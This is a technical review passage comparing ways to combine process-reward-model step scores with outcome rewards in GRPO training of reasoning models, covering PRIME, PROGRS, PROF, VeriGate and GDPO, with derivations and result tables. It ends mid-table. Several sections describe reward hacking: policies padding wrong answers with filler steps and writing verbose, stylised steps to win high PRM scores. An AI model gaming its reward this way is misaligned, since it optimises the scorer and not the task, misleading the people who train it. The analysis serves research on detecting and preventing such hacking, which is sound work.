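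How well the pooling works depends on how well the reward model generalises. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that token-level implicit rewards can fit their training data as well as explicit PRMs do but often generalise poorly. Frequent updates on the policy's latest responses reduce how far the reward model has to generalise, which may explain why PRIME benefits so much from them. Small format changes can also matter. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which compares PRMs, left step separators out of the implicit PRM's input because they would have changed the probabilities from which it computes rewards.

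### Larger units for agents and conversations

Later methods apply implicit rewards to larger units than tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization* applies them to the turns of a conversation. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) gives one reward to each action of an agent, such as a click on a web page. Its reward model learns from pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task, and its reference model is the previous version of the policy instead of a frozen model. Cui and colleagues had tried a similarly updated reference model in PRIME and found it made little difference to training rewards.

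PRIME's loss accepts any outcome between 0 and 1, and Cui and colleagues trained on the fraction of tests that a program passed. *AgentRM* (2025) is therefore too strict in describing PRIME as applicable only to tasks with binary outcomes. For agents that make partial progress, that paper replaces the classification loss with a squared error, so the same log-ratio learns to predict how much of the task an agent completed.

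## Adding process scores to an outcome reward: weights, centring and filtering

PRIME's process reward comes from the same answer checks as its outcome reward. Other methods use step scores that add information from a reference solution or from a PRM trained on labelled steps, so their designers have to decide how much these scores should count relative to an exact check of the answer. The obvious way to combine the two is a weighted sum, but under GRPO the weight often has a different effect from the one intended.

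### Weighted sums with checkable steps

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, varied the weight while keeping everything else fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K using GRPO and five responses per problem. GSM8K includes worked solutions, so a script can score the steps without a PRM. A step counts as correct if it matches a calculation in the reference solution. The process reward $u$ is the share of a response's steps that match, with a penalty if the response has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. With $z$ for the outcome reward and $\alpha$ for the process weight, a response earns

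$$R=\alpha u+(1-\alpha)z$$

The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 test problems and three measures of reasoning quality on 45 of them. Palandye and colleagues report these three measures for only some of the models. Validity is the share of solutions free of contradictions and unsupported jumps. Excess steps measures how far the number of steps differs from the reference.

| Process weight | Accuracy (%) | Validity | Excess steps | Matching steps |
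|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.13 | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| 1 (process only) | 63.73 | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 61.10 | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 57.40 | | | |
| 0.1 | 49.30 | | | |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75 | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |

Process-only training beat outcome-only training by ten points, but "process-only" is a misleading name. The worked solutions in GSM8K end with the calculation that produces the answer, so a response that matches every reference step also has the right answer. The process reward therefore includes a good part of the outcome reward, and the comparison is closer to partial credit versus all-or-nothing credit. Partial credit should help a very small model, which often gets some calculations right but the answer wrong.

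On the 45 problems, only ten of the process-only model's solutions were valid, compared with 18 for outcome-only training and 25 for the untrained model. Its solutions also differed most from the reference length and had the lowest share of matching steps, the quantity its reward was based on. These results contradict the abstract's claim that process-only training produced more valid steps and solutions closer to the reference in length. The model with a process weight of 0.9 did best on validity and matching steps, and lost less than three points of accuracy.

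Accuracy falls as the process weight shrinks. At 0.1 it is 4.45 points below outcome-only training, although one would expect such a small weight to have almost no effect. Each result comes from a single training run, so the drop may be chance. Palandye and colleagues suspect conflicting optimisation signals, but there is a more specific possible explanation in the algebra of GRPO.

### The weight that cancels

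Suppose every response in a group has a wrong answer, so that $z=0$ throughout. The rewards are then $\alpha u_i$, their mean is $\alpha\bar u$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha\sigma_u$, so GRPO's advantages are

$$\hat A_i=\frac{\alpha u_i-\alpha\bar u}{\alpha\sigma_u}=\frac{u_i-\bar u}{\sigma_u}$$

The process weight has disappeared. In such a group, a weight of 0.1 produces exactly the same update as a weight of 1. The same happens when all the answers are right, because the constant $1-\alpha$ drops out with the mean. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so the cancellation fails only if $\alpha\sigma_u$ is about as small as that constant.)

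*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for groups whose responses all give the same answer, and notes that the weight generally does not cancel when the answers differ. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) formalises the cancellation for agents that rarely succeed. Small extra rewards give a full-strength signal to groups of failures that would otherwise have none. Skipping those groups only partly repaired the damage.

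The running example shows how abrupt the change is. If the process reward is the mean step score, B, the plain wrong answer, scores 0.575 and C, the padded one, scores 0.638. With a process weight of 0.1, their rewards differ by 0.006. If the group also contains A, which is correct, the advantages are 1.41 for A, −0.71 for B and −0.70 for C, nearly the same as with the outcome reward alone. Without A, they are −1 for B and 1 for C. The same difference in reward now produces a gap in advantage about 140 times as large, and training reinforces the padded answer.

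Groups of correct answers have a similar problem. Suppose all five responses to a GSM8K problem are right, but four match every reference step and the fifth, which takes a different route, matches only three of four. The fifth gets an advantage of −2, whatever the process weight. A single wrong answer among five also gets −2 under outcome-only training, so GRPO penalizes an unusual correct solution as strongly as a mistake.

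This could explain the dip at 0.1. With a process weight of 0.1, the outcome reward dominates in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When the answers are all right or all wrong, only the process reward distinguishes the responses. The policy is then trained mainly towards correct answers in some groups and towards matching steps in the rest, whereas a weight of 0.9 favours matching steps in both kinds of group. Uniform groups would not be rare with five responses, since a policy that solves a problem 10% of the time gets all five wrong in 59% of groups.

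Nobody has tested this explanation, and it is incomplete. It accounts for a jump between a weight of 0 and a weight of 0.1, but not for the jump's direction, since matching the reference steps evidently helps when it is the only goal. Repeating the run at 0.1 with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would test the explanation directly. If the cancellation is the cause, accuracy should return to roughly that of outcome-only training.

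Dividing by the standard deviation is much less of a problem when the reward is simply 0 or 1. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), with eight responses the divisor then varies by a factor of at most 1.51 among groups that contain both outcomes. Fractional rewards have no such limit. That paper's recommendation task rewarded an item by the share of people who had named it, and an item named by one person in 40 could get the same advantage as one named by all 40. One run diverged after about 850 steps, although another trained normally with a control on length. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, GRPO's update gets noisier as the variance of the rewards for a prompt falls.

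### Normalising each reward separately

The simplest remedy is not to divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how three algorithms use it. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Under Dr. GRPO, process scores with a weight of 0.1 contribute a tenth as much to the advantage as they would with a weight of 1, in every group. DAPO's filter wouldn't solve the problem if it used the combined reward, because a group of wrong answers with varied process scores has a standard deviation above zero and would be kept.

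Another remedy is to normalise each reward before adding them up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, apply the weights to the normalised values:

$$\hat A_i=\alpha\,\frac{u_i-\bar u}{\sigma_u}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{z_i-\bar z}{\sigma_z}$$

They then rescale the advantages of the whole batch together. In a group of wrong answers, the outcome term is zero and the process term keeps its weight, so before the rescaling B and C get −0.1 and 0.1 instead of −1 and 1.

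Normalising each reward separately was designed to prevent a different loss of information. Suppose two responses can each earn two yes-or-no rewards, and the first earns neither. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. With separate normalisation, the advantages are twice as large when the second earns both rather than one.

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested the method on rewards for format, length and bug-free code, not on step scores. In a tool-calling task, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs when trained with the method and 30.2% with GRPO. Its output had the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward probably outweighed the format reward.

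Normalising process scores separately restores their weight but discards the size of the differences between them. In a group of two, scores of 0.80 and 0.81 end up as far apart as scores of 0.2 and 0.9. Differences that are only noise in the PRM's scores therefore affect the policy as much as differences that reflect a real error in a response.

Even when weights work as intended, they are not always enough to prioritise one reward over another. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues combined the outcome reward with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, which is much easier to earn. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct responses worked better. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 57.7%, compared with 53.1% when every short response earned the reward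 and 55.4% before training. The same problem can arise with process scores, because a policy can usually learn to score well on a PRM sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems.

*PAPO* (2026) uses the same condition for process scores. It scores only the correct responses and normalises these scores among themselves, so well-written steps can't raise the reward for a wrong answer. *VeriGate* instead uses process scores only when every answer is wrong.

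When scores apply to single steps, the process term can also vary within a response. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) standardises the scores of all steps in a group together and adds them to a separately standardised outcome advantage. *PRPO* (2026) also adds an outcome advantage to centred step scores. According to the paper, training on the centred step scores alone can collapse prematurely, even if the process rewards are perfectly estimated. In the record-based method of Wang and colleagues, the tokens of the final answer receive only the outcome advantage.

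### Exact step checks on other tasks

Synthetic problems allow more reliable step checks than matching against one worked solution. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated reasoning tasks from explicit elementary operations, so that a program could parse a solution and verify every step. They combined these checks with outcome rewards and found that process-level rewards reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more faithful. Their checker cannot be misled by a fluent mistake, so the result supports process rewards in principle but is only weak evidence of how well a learned PRM would do.

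In medicine, an official procedure can serve as the reference solution. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, trained a supervisor model to judge how strongly published evidence links a gene to a disease. The supervisor sends articles to six other agents, each of which looks for one type of experimental evidence. The outcome reward depends on how close the supervisor's verdict is to an expert panel's on a five-level scale. The process reward depends on how well its calls to the other agents match the evidence the experts had recorded. Both rewards range from −4 to 4 and have equal weight.

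With Qwen3-4B as the supervisor, outcome-only training raised accuracy from 0.195 to 0.732, but the F1 score for the collected evidence fell slightly, from 0.417 to 0.392. F1 is high only if a system neither misses much evidence nor invents any. Adding the process reward raised F1 to 0.520 and left accuracy at 0.732. The abstract gives 0.750 accuracy for the combined reward, but in the detailed results this model reached that figure only after Lee and colleagues had also fine-tuned the other agents.

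Across three model sizes, with and without the division of labour, the combined reward improved accuracy in four of six settings, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. Each change in accuracy amounted to at most eight of the 220 test cases. Evidence quality improved in all six settings, and by much more. The process reward did little for the verdicts but clearly improved the process, which matters where a clinician has to check the evidence behind a verdict.

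### PROGRS: centring the scores of wrong answers

A learned PRM makes mixing harder because it can give high scores to a solution that is fluent but wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives an example in which the policy had to maximise a ratio of two expressions in four positive numbers. The policy's solution assumed that all four were equal and arrived at 3/4, while the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, about 0.81. Each step followed plausibly from the last, and the whole solution got a process score of 0.736.

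Their method, PROGRS, subtracts from each wrong answer's process score the average score of the wrong answers in its group. Here the average was 0.643, so the bonus shrank to $0.736-0.643=0.093$. Correct answers keep their full scores. With $\tilde S_i$ for the result and $\hat A_i^{\text{out}}$ for GRPO's usual advantage on the outcome reward, the total is

$$\hat A_i=\hat A_i^{\text{out}}+\alpha\tilde S_i$$

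If this answer belonged to a group of eight with one correct response, its outcome advantage would be −0.38. With $\alpha = 1$, adding the raw process score would bring the total to 0.36, so the update would make a wrong answer more likely. Adding the centred score instead would give −0.29. The process term is added to the outcome advantage after the division by the standard deviation, so its weight doesn't cancel in groups where every answer is wrong.

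The process score of a response comes from a frozen 7-billion-parameter PRM. PROGRS splits the steps into consecutive blocks of three, takes the mean score $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each block, and computes

$$0.6\,m\,e^{-2\sigma/m}+0.4\,m$$

The score for the response is the average over its blocks. The exponential is a coherence penalty, which lowers a block's score when its step scores vary a lot. In the running example, the scores are 0.86 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.51 for C. After centring, B has −0.07 and C has 0.07. PROGRS thus ranks the padded wrong answer above the plain one, partly because a block of filler steps with identical scores gets no coherence penalty. Centring limits the damage because the gains and losses of wrong answers cancel out within each group, but it can't correct their order.

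### What centring does to the gradient

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. They rely on the score-function identity, which also justifies ordinary baselines. Averaged over everything the policy $\pi_\theta$ might write, the gradient of the log-probability is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

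The identity requires a sum over all responses, and PROGRS subtracts its average only from the wrong ones. With $p$ for the probability that the policy answers correctly, the restricted sum is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta(1-p)=-\nabla_\theta p$$

This is zero only when no small change to the policy would affect its accuracy. Subtracting a constant $m$ from the scores of wrong answers therefore adds $m\nabla_\theta p$ to the expected process gradient, and an extra outcome reward of $m$ would add exactly the same. (In practice $m$ is an average over the same responses, which brings in a further correction that is small when the group contains many wrong answers.)

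If only one wrong answer is possible and the PRM scores it 0.7, the policy receives a raw process reward of 0.7 for writing it. After centring, that reward is zero, so the two rewards can't lead to the same expected update.

Centring also pushes the policy towards correct answers. The average raw score of wrong answers in the experiments was about 0.56. If correct answers averaged 0.8, centring would widen the gap between right and wrong answers in the process reward from 0.24 to 0.8. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that removing the centring step in the experiments also removes part of the reward for being right. A larger outcome weight might have restored that part without centring.

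### Results with and without centring

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH problems because training on that level gave the best accuracy on MATH-500. The outcome-only runs used DAPO. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Training | Responses per problem | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4 | 48.8 | 14.6 | 31.3 |
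| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9 | 59.0 | 22.1 | 35.1 |
| PROGRS without coherence penalty | 8 | 71.8 | 50.5 | 20.2 | 33.5 |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 30.8 |
| PROGRS | 4 | 74.1 | 50.3 | 23.6 | 35.7 |
| Scores centred over the whole group | 4 | 63.8 | 50.8 | 14.1 | 30.4 |

On MATH-500, PROGRS beat outcome-only training by more than five points with half as many responses per problem. The response count leaves out the compute used by the PRM, which has more than four times as many parameters as the policy and has to score every response.

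Without centring, the advantage on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench vanished. The last row is more informative about why. It subtracts one average from every response in the group, right or wrong, which is a true baseline and does not change the direction of the expected gradient. If noise had been the main problem, this should have helped too, but it scored about ten points below PROGRS on MATH-500 when both used four responses. The gain therefore more likely comes from the extra push towards correct answers. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues did not run outcome-only training with four responses, so it isn't clear how much of the low score is due to the small group.

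They report averages over ten random seeds, with standard deviations of about one point or less on MATH-500. They do not say whether each seed is a new training run or only a new evaluation of the same trained model, and they refer to both "independent runs" and "evaluation runs". They also specify greedy decoding, which should give almost the same answers every time from the same model, yet the spread on AMC 2023 is as high as 5.6 points. If the seeds repeat only the evaluation, the error bars do not include differences between training runs.

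The results with a larger policy model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, give some reason for caution. PROGRS with eight responses reached 81.5% on MATH-500, against 77.3% for the stronger of the two outcome-only runs. But that outcome-only run scored higher on AMC 2023, 66.0% to 57.0%, and slightly higher on both AIME sets. With four responses, PROGRS reached only 70.9% on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter model, below the 74.1% it had reached with the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model's lower score is hard to explain except by large variation between training runs or by settings that suited the smaller model.

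### PROF: using the scores to choose training examples

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses process scores only to filter responses. Its method, PROF, samples more responses than it needs, discards those on which the PRM and the answer check disagree, and trains on the rest with the outcome reward alone.

For each problem, PROF divides the responses into right and wrong ones. It decides how many of each to keep so that the two numbers are as close to equal as possible. Among the right answers it keeps those with the highest mean step scores, after a deduction for responses that consist of a single step or of very many. One version, PROF-POS, picks the wrong answers at random. The other, PROF-BOTH, is meant to keep the wrong answers with the weakest steps, because a wrong answer with mostly sound steps would teach the policy to avoid good reasoning. (The printed algorithm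 seems to do the opposite. It multiplies a wrong answer's score by −1, which already reverses the order, and then keeps the bottom of the list.)

If the policy had also written a fourth response that reached the right answer through a mistake, and PROF-BOTH kept two of the four, it would keep A and B. C's filler raises its mean score to 0.64, so PROF-BOTH drops it and its wrong answer isn't penalised. But C earns no reward either, so padding can't make a wrong answer more likely, which is the main protection against reward hacking.

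The baselines are outcome-only GRPO and a blend whose reward is the outcome reward plus 0.8 times the mean step score. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

| Policy | Outcome only | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

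The blend did worse than the outcome reward alone for all three policies. Under the blend, responses grew longer without limit and became repetitive, and the variety of the policy's output collapsed. Ye and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to raise its average score with verbose steps. The cancelling weight may have contributed, because GRPO normalises the blended reward. In any group where the answers were all right or all wrong, the mean step score alone would have determined the update, at full strength. Ye and colleagues did not try the blend with a separately normalised or centred process score, so the experiment is stronger evidence against naive mixing than against mixing in general.

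PROF's gains are smaller and depend on the version. PROF-BOTH fell below outcome-only training on the LLaMA model, whose text differs from what the Qwen-based PRM was trained to score. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PROF-POS was slightly behind outcome-only training on four benchmarks, and its higher average comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. PROF-BOTH's results on the same model are more convincing, with gains of 1.5 to 2.3 points on the three larger benchmarks.

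Sampling extra responses also takes more compute. Ye and colleagues therefore compared the two methods at equal estimated compute, counting sampling, training and the PRM, and PROF still scored almost two points higher. Filtering also helped RAFT++, an algorithm that trains only on correct responses. With eight samples per problem, filtering raised the average from 37.75% to 39.29%, although training used only half the samples.

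PRM quality made surprisingly little difference. When a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM replaced the 7-billion-parameter one, PROF-POS averaged 51.0% and PROF-BOTH 50.5% on the larger Qwen model. Ye and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it also leaves open how much the step scores contribute. The scores do seem to matter, since random filtering that just balanced right and wrong answers was only slightly better than outcome-only training. Filtering right answers mattered more than filtering wrong ones, and ranking all responses in one list worked worst because it removed too many wrong answers.

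### Right answers with flawed reasoning

PROF is meant to improve the reasoning as well as the answers. Ye and colleagues had Claude check 2,000 samples from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, and it found flaws in 26.3% of the responses with correct answers. One of these responses tried to identify a counterfeit coin by weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, which gives no useful information, but it still reached the right minimum of two weighings. An outcome reward reinforces such a solution as much as a sound one.

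PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct responses, which removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Discarding a random half would have removed about 50%. The filter therefore reduced the share of correct responses with flaws from 26% to about 18%, a modest improvement.

Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct test responses from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained with outcome-only GRPO. Both methods shared a larger drop: the flawed share fell from about 26% to 8% during training on outcome rewards alone, although the two checks used different samples. Outcome rewards can reinforce flawed solutions, but a sound method reaches the right answer more reliably than a flawed one, so the outcome reward favours it over many problems.

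PROF can filter out correct answers with flawed steps only when there are more correct answers than it needs to keep. If it keeps eight of 16 responses and only three of the 16 are correct, it keeps all three, even if their steps are flawed. If none is correct, the policy learns nothing from the group, even if the step scores differ widely. PROGRS does learn from such groups, but it relies on the PRM's ranking of wrong answers, including its ranking of C above B.

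## VeriGate: using process scores only when every answer is wrong

When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, neither outcome-only GRPO nor PROF provides a training signal. VeriGate, which Agrawal and colleagues published in May 2026, uses a PRM only for these problems, replacing the missing outcome signal with sums of step scores. When some answers are right and some wrong, it trains with ordinary GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.8% after training with VeriGate and 24.8% after GRPO. Restricting the PRM to all-wrong groups prevents most of the damage it can do, but VeriGate still rewards answers padded with extra steps within those groups.

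### How often a group has no signal

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ independent responses. The probability that they all get the same outcome reward, which leaves GRPO with no reward signal, is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, the chance of a uniform group is under 1% for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Most groups are uniform when the success rate is below about 8%. Doubling the group to 16 responses lowers the 66% to 44% but also doubles the compute needed for sampling.

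Such problems can make up much of a training set. Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, their smaller policy, got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of MATH prompts before training. After one pass of GRPO, 2,969 of the roughly 7,500 MATH prompts still produced only wrong answers, compared with 280 GSM8K prompts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which concerns policies fine-tuned for too long before reinforcement learning, reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training.

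Uniform groups don't disappear as the policy improves, because more groups have only correct answers. In *PAPO*, the share of uniform groups rose from about 40% to 69% while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained, and accuracy levelled off at the same time. VeriGate doesn't apply process scores to all-correct groups. *HaPRL* (2026), a method for agents that search through images, instead multiplies the process score by the outcome reward, so the score can rank correct answers but a group of wrong ones still gets zero.

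A group that gives no signal wastes computing power but doesn't push the policy in a bad direction. *Beyond Variance* (2026) makes this point about GRPO-style training, where such groups are frequent and the algorithm in effect skips them. A PRM's updates on these groups therefore have to be better than no update, even though these are the problems where the answer check helps the PRM least.

### The switch between two kinds of credit

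VeriGate calculates the advantage of step $j$ in response $i$ as follows. The score of step $k$ is $s_{i,k}$, and the response has $n_i$ steps.

$$\hat A_{i,j}=\begin{cases}\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} & \text{if the group has right and wrong answers}\\[4pt] \dfrac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma_c} & \text{if every answer is wrong}\end{cases}\qquad c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{n_i}s_{i,k}$$

Here $c_{i,j}$ is the step's return under sum-form credit. The mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ are computed over every step of every response in the group, and all tokens in a step share its advantage.

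In the running example, VeriGate does not use the PRM's scores if the group contains A, which is correct. Without A, the step scores of B and C determine the whole update.

This design needs no weight for mixing the two rewards, which GRPO would cancel in all-wrong groups anyway. VeriGate in effect accepts the full-strength process signal there and removes it everywhere else. (PROGRS also uses process scores in all-wrong groups, but keeps an adjustable weight on them.)

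VeriGate scales the process advantages to a standard deviation of 1, so a group of all-wrong answers can change the policy about as much as a mixed group. On MATH, 45.6% of prompts produce only wrong answers, so nearly half of the early training signal would come from the PRM. That share shrinks as the policy solves more problems, but the PRM continues to supply the signal for any problem the policy never solves.

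The switch to process scores is also abrupt. In a group of eight with one right answer, each wrong response gets an advantage of −0.38. If that one right answer had been wrong too, the PRM would have ranked all eight, and some of the wrong responses would have had positive advantages. At a success rate of 5%, a given wrong response has a 70% chance of being in an all-wrong group.

### Where the gain comes from

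Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller policy for 900 steps with eight responses per prompt. The PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues built with filtered labels. One of the alternatives they tested used the product of a response's step scores as its only reward, with and without the switch to outcome rewards in mixed groups. The table gives the unweighted average, calculated from the individual results on AIME 2024, AMC, GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

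| Method | Signal in all-wrong groups | Signal in mixed groups | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | outcome | 24.8 |
| DAPO | none (resamples) | outcome | 24.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | none | outcome | 26.6 |
| Product of scores | product | product | 10.0 |
| Product of scores, gated | product | outcome | 26.7 |
| Summed step scores, ungated | sum from each step on | sum from each step on | 21.7 |
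| Single step scores, gated | each step's own score | outcome | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | sum from each step on | outcome | 27.8 |

Using the product as the only reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 31.2%, from 71.1% with GRPO. Using the product only in all-wrong groups raised average accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, which is 1.9 points above GRPO. Replacing it with step-level sums added another 1.1 points. Most of the gain over GRPO thus comes from deciding when to use the PRM, and less from dividing credit among the steps. Step-level credit mattered far more without the gate, where it scored 11.7 points above the product, but both ungated methods did worse than GRPO, which doesn't use the PRM.

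The product reward did much less harm to the larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 40.9% with it and 42.0% with GRPO. That run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so the policy may have been less able to exploit the PRM. Agrawal and colleagues report no results for an ungated version of VeriGate at this size, so the evidence for the gate comes mostly from the small model.

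The VeriGate abstract reports improvements of "about 20% and 12%" for the smaller and larger policies. These figures are averages of the relative improvements on six benchmarks. The smaller policy's accuracy rose from 15.10% to 27.71% on AMC, a relative improvement of 83.5%, and from 71.11% to 72.10% on GSM8K, a relative improvement of 1.4%. Averaging relative improvements gives the most weight to benchmarks on which the policy started out weak. In absolute terms, average accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the smaller policy and 1.6 for the larger.

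AMC also accounts for more than two thirds of the smaller policy's absolute gain. The other five benchmarks average 27.8% with VeriGate, 26.7% with GRPO and 28.8% with Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM. Most of the AMC scores are consistent with a test set of 83 questions, so VeriGate's lead there would be about ten questions. For the larger policy, the scores on GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, as they would be if each test had 300 questions. If so, VeriGate's total gain over GRPO at that size is 12 more correct answers out of about 1,285, with answers sampled at random rather than decoded greedily.

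### Training on the hard problems alone

Agrawal and colleagues also trained the smaller policy only on the prompts that still had no right answers after one pass of GRPO. This tests the fallback most directly, because the PRM supplies almost all the signal. The table again gives averages over the six benchmarks.

| Training prompts | GRPO | Product of scores | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,969 hard MATH prompts | 14.9 | 23.4 | 24.7 |
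| 280 hard GSM8K prompts | 21.8 | 22.2 | 23.9 |

VeriGate led in both cases, but its large lead on the MATH prompts may be partly because GRPO training made the policy worse. If GRPO had learned nothing from either set, its two scores should be close. They differ by 7 points, and its accuracy on GSM8K is 49.4% after training on the hard MATH prompts, compared with 61.5% after training on the hard GSM8K prompts. Occasional lucky answers, which get large advantages under GRPO, may have pushed the policy in unhelpful directions.

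More surprisingly, the product used alone no longer ruined the policy. The policy averaged 23.4% after training on the hard MATH prompts, compared with 10.0% after training on the ordinary mixture. On the easier problems in that mixture, the product replaced an answer check that could have guided the policy well. This fits the ablation results, in which the product did well as long as it wasn't used in mixed groups.

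### Adding the answer check to every step

To test whether gating works better than combining the rewards, Agrawal and colleagues added the outcome reward to the process reward on every prompt. They gave each step of a correct response a bonus $\lambda$ and tried values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Larger values did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, particularly on GSM8K and AMC. They conclude that the two signals work better when used separately.

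The blend that VeriGate tests, however, gives correct responses a larger bonus for having more steps. Because VeriGate sums rewards over steps, a correct response with $n$ steps receives a total bonus of $n\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, a four-step solution gets a bonus of 4 and a ten-step solution gets 10 for the same answer. At $\lambda=0.25$, response A in the running example gains only 1, which is still too little to put it ahead of C, the padded wrong answer. The result is evidence against this blend, but not against adding the outcome reward once per response or normalising the two rewards separately, as *GDPO* does.

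### A second PRM as referee

The policy trained on products learned to get high scores from its PRM even when its answers were wrong. On a problem about nested circles and squares, it opened with a step that only restated the question, continued in a tidy step-by-step format, and ended with a wrong answer, yet received a high process score. Agrawal and colleagues compared the wrong answers that the PRM rated highly with those it rated poorly. The highly rated ones tended to have more words and steps, and certain stylistic words recurred in them.

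The product's usual penalty for length nearly vanishes when the PRM is confident. Twenty steps at 0.99 still have a product of 0.82.

Agrawal and colleagues checked whether VeriGate's policy had learned the same tricks by scoring responses with both the training PRM and the Math-Shepherd PRM, which was not used in training.

| Policy trained with | Training PRM | Math-Shepherd PRM | Correct answers |
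|---|---|---|---|
| Product of scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The product-reward policy scored better than VeriGate on the training PRM but far worse on the independent one, Math-Shepherd, which is good evidence that the product reward led to hacking. VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score also suggests that its responses were less degenerate. But the table has no row for GRPO or the untrained policy, so it compares VeriGate only with a policy already known to have gone wrong.

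The last column weakens the claim that VeriGate improves reasoning. Almost all responses under both methods had wrong answers, and VeriGate's were right no more often. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that in their reward-hacking analysis, which used hard prompts, the outcome reward stayed close to zero for GRPO, the product reward and VeriGate. They also write that VeriGate reduces the share of prompts without a correct answer substantially faster, but the figure they cite plots how many responses exceed various PRM scores.

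Agrawal and colleagues define the PRM reward in their hacking analysis as the product of the step scores, but VeriGate trains on their sum. If the comparison above also uses the product, a low score on the training PRM doesn't rule out exploitation of the sum, because padding a solution with extra steps raises the sum but lowers the product. The number of steps and the sum of their scores would be more informative.

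### What the invariance proof covers

Agrawal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect resistance to hacking. Suppose a change in the policy's writing turns every summed reward $c_{i,j}$ in the group into $a\,c_{i,j}+b$, with $a$ above zero. The mean becomes $a\bar c+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma_c$, so

$$\frac{(a\,c_{i,j}+b)-(a\bar c+b)}{a\,\sigma_c}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

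and the advantages stay the same. A policy cannot gain by raising all its scores together.

The proof is correct, but it covers only a shift in the sums, not in the step scores that go into them. If every step score rises by 0.1, the sum at the first step of an eight-step response rises by 0.8 and the sum at its last step by only 0.1, so the advantages change. The property is also not specific to VeriGate, since shifting or rescaling any reward that GRPO normalises within a group, including the product, leaves the advantages unchanged.

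Padding adds steps to some responses and not to others, so it is neither a shift nor a rescaling. The table shows the results when B and C form a group. The twelve sums have a mean of 2.27 and a standard deviation of 1.44.

| Response | Sum from each step on | VeriGate's advantage |
|---|---|---|
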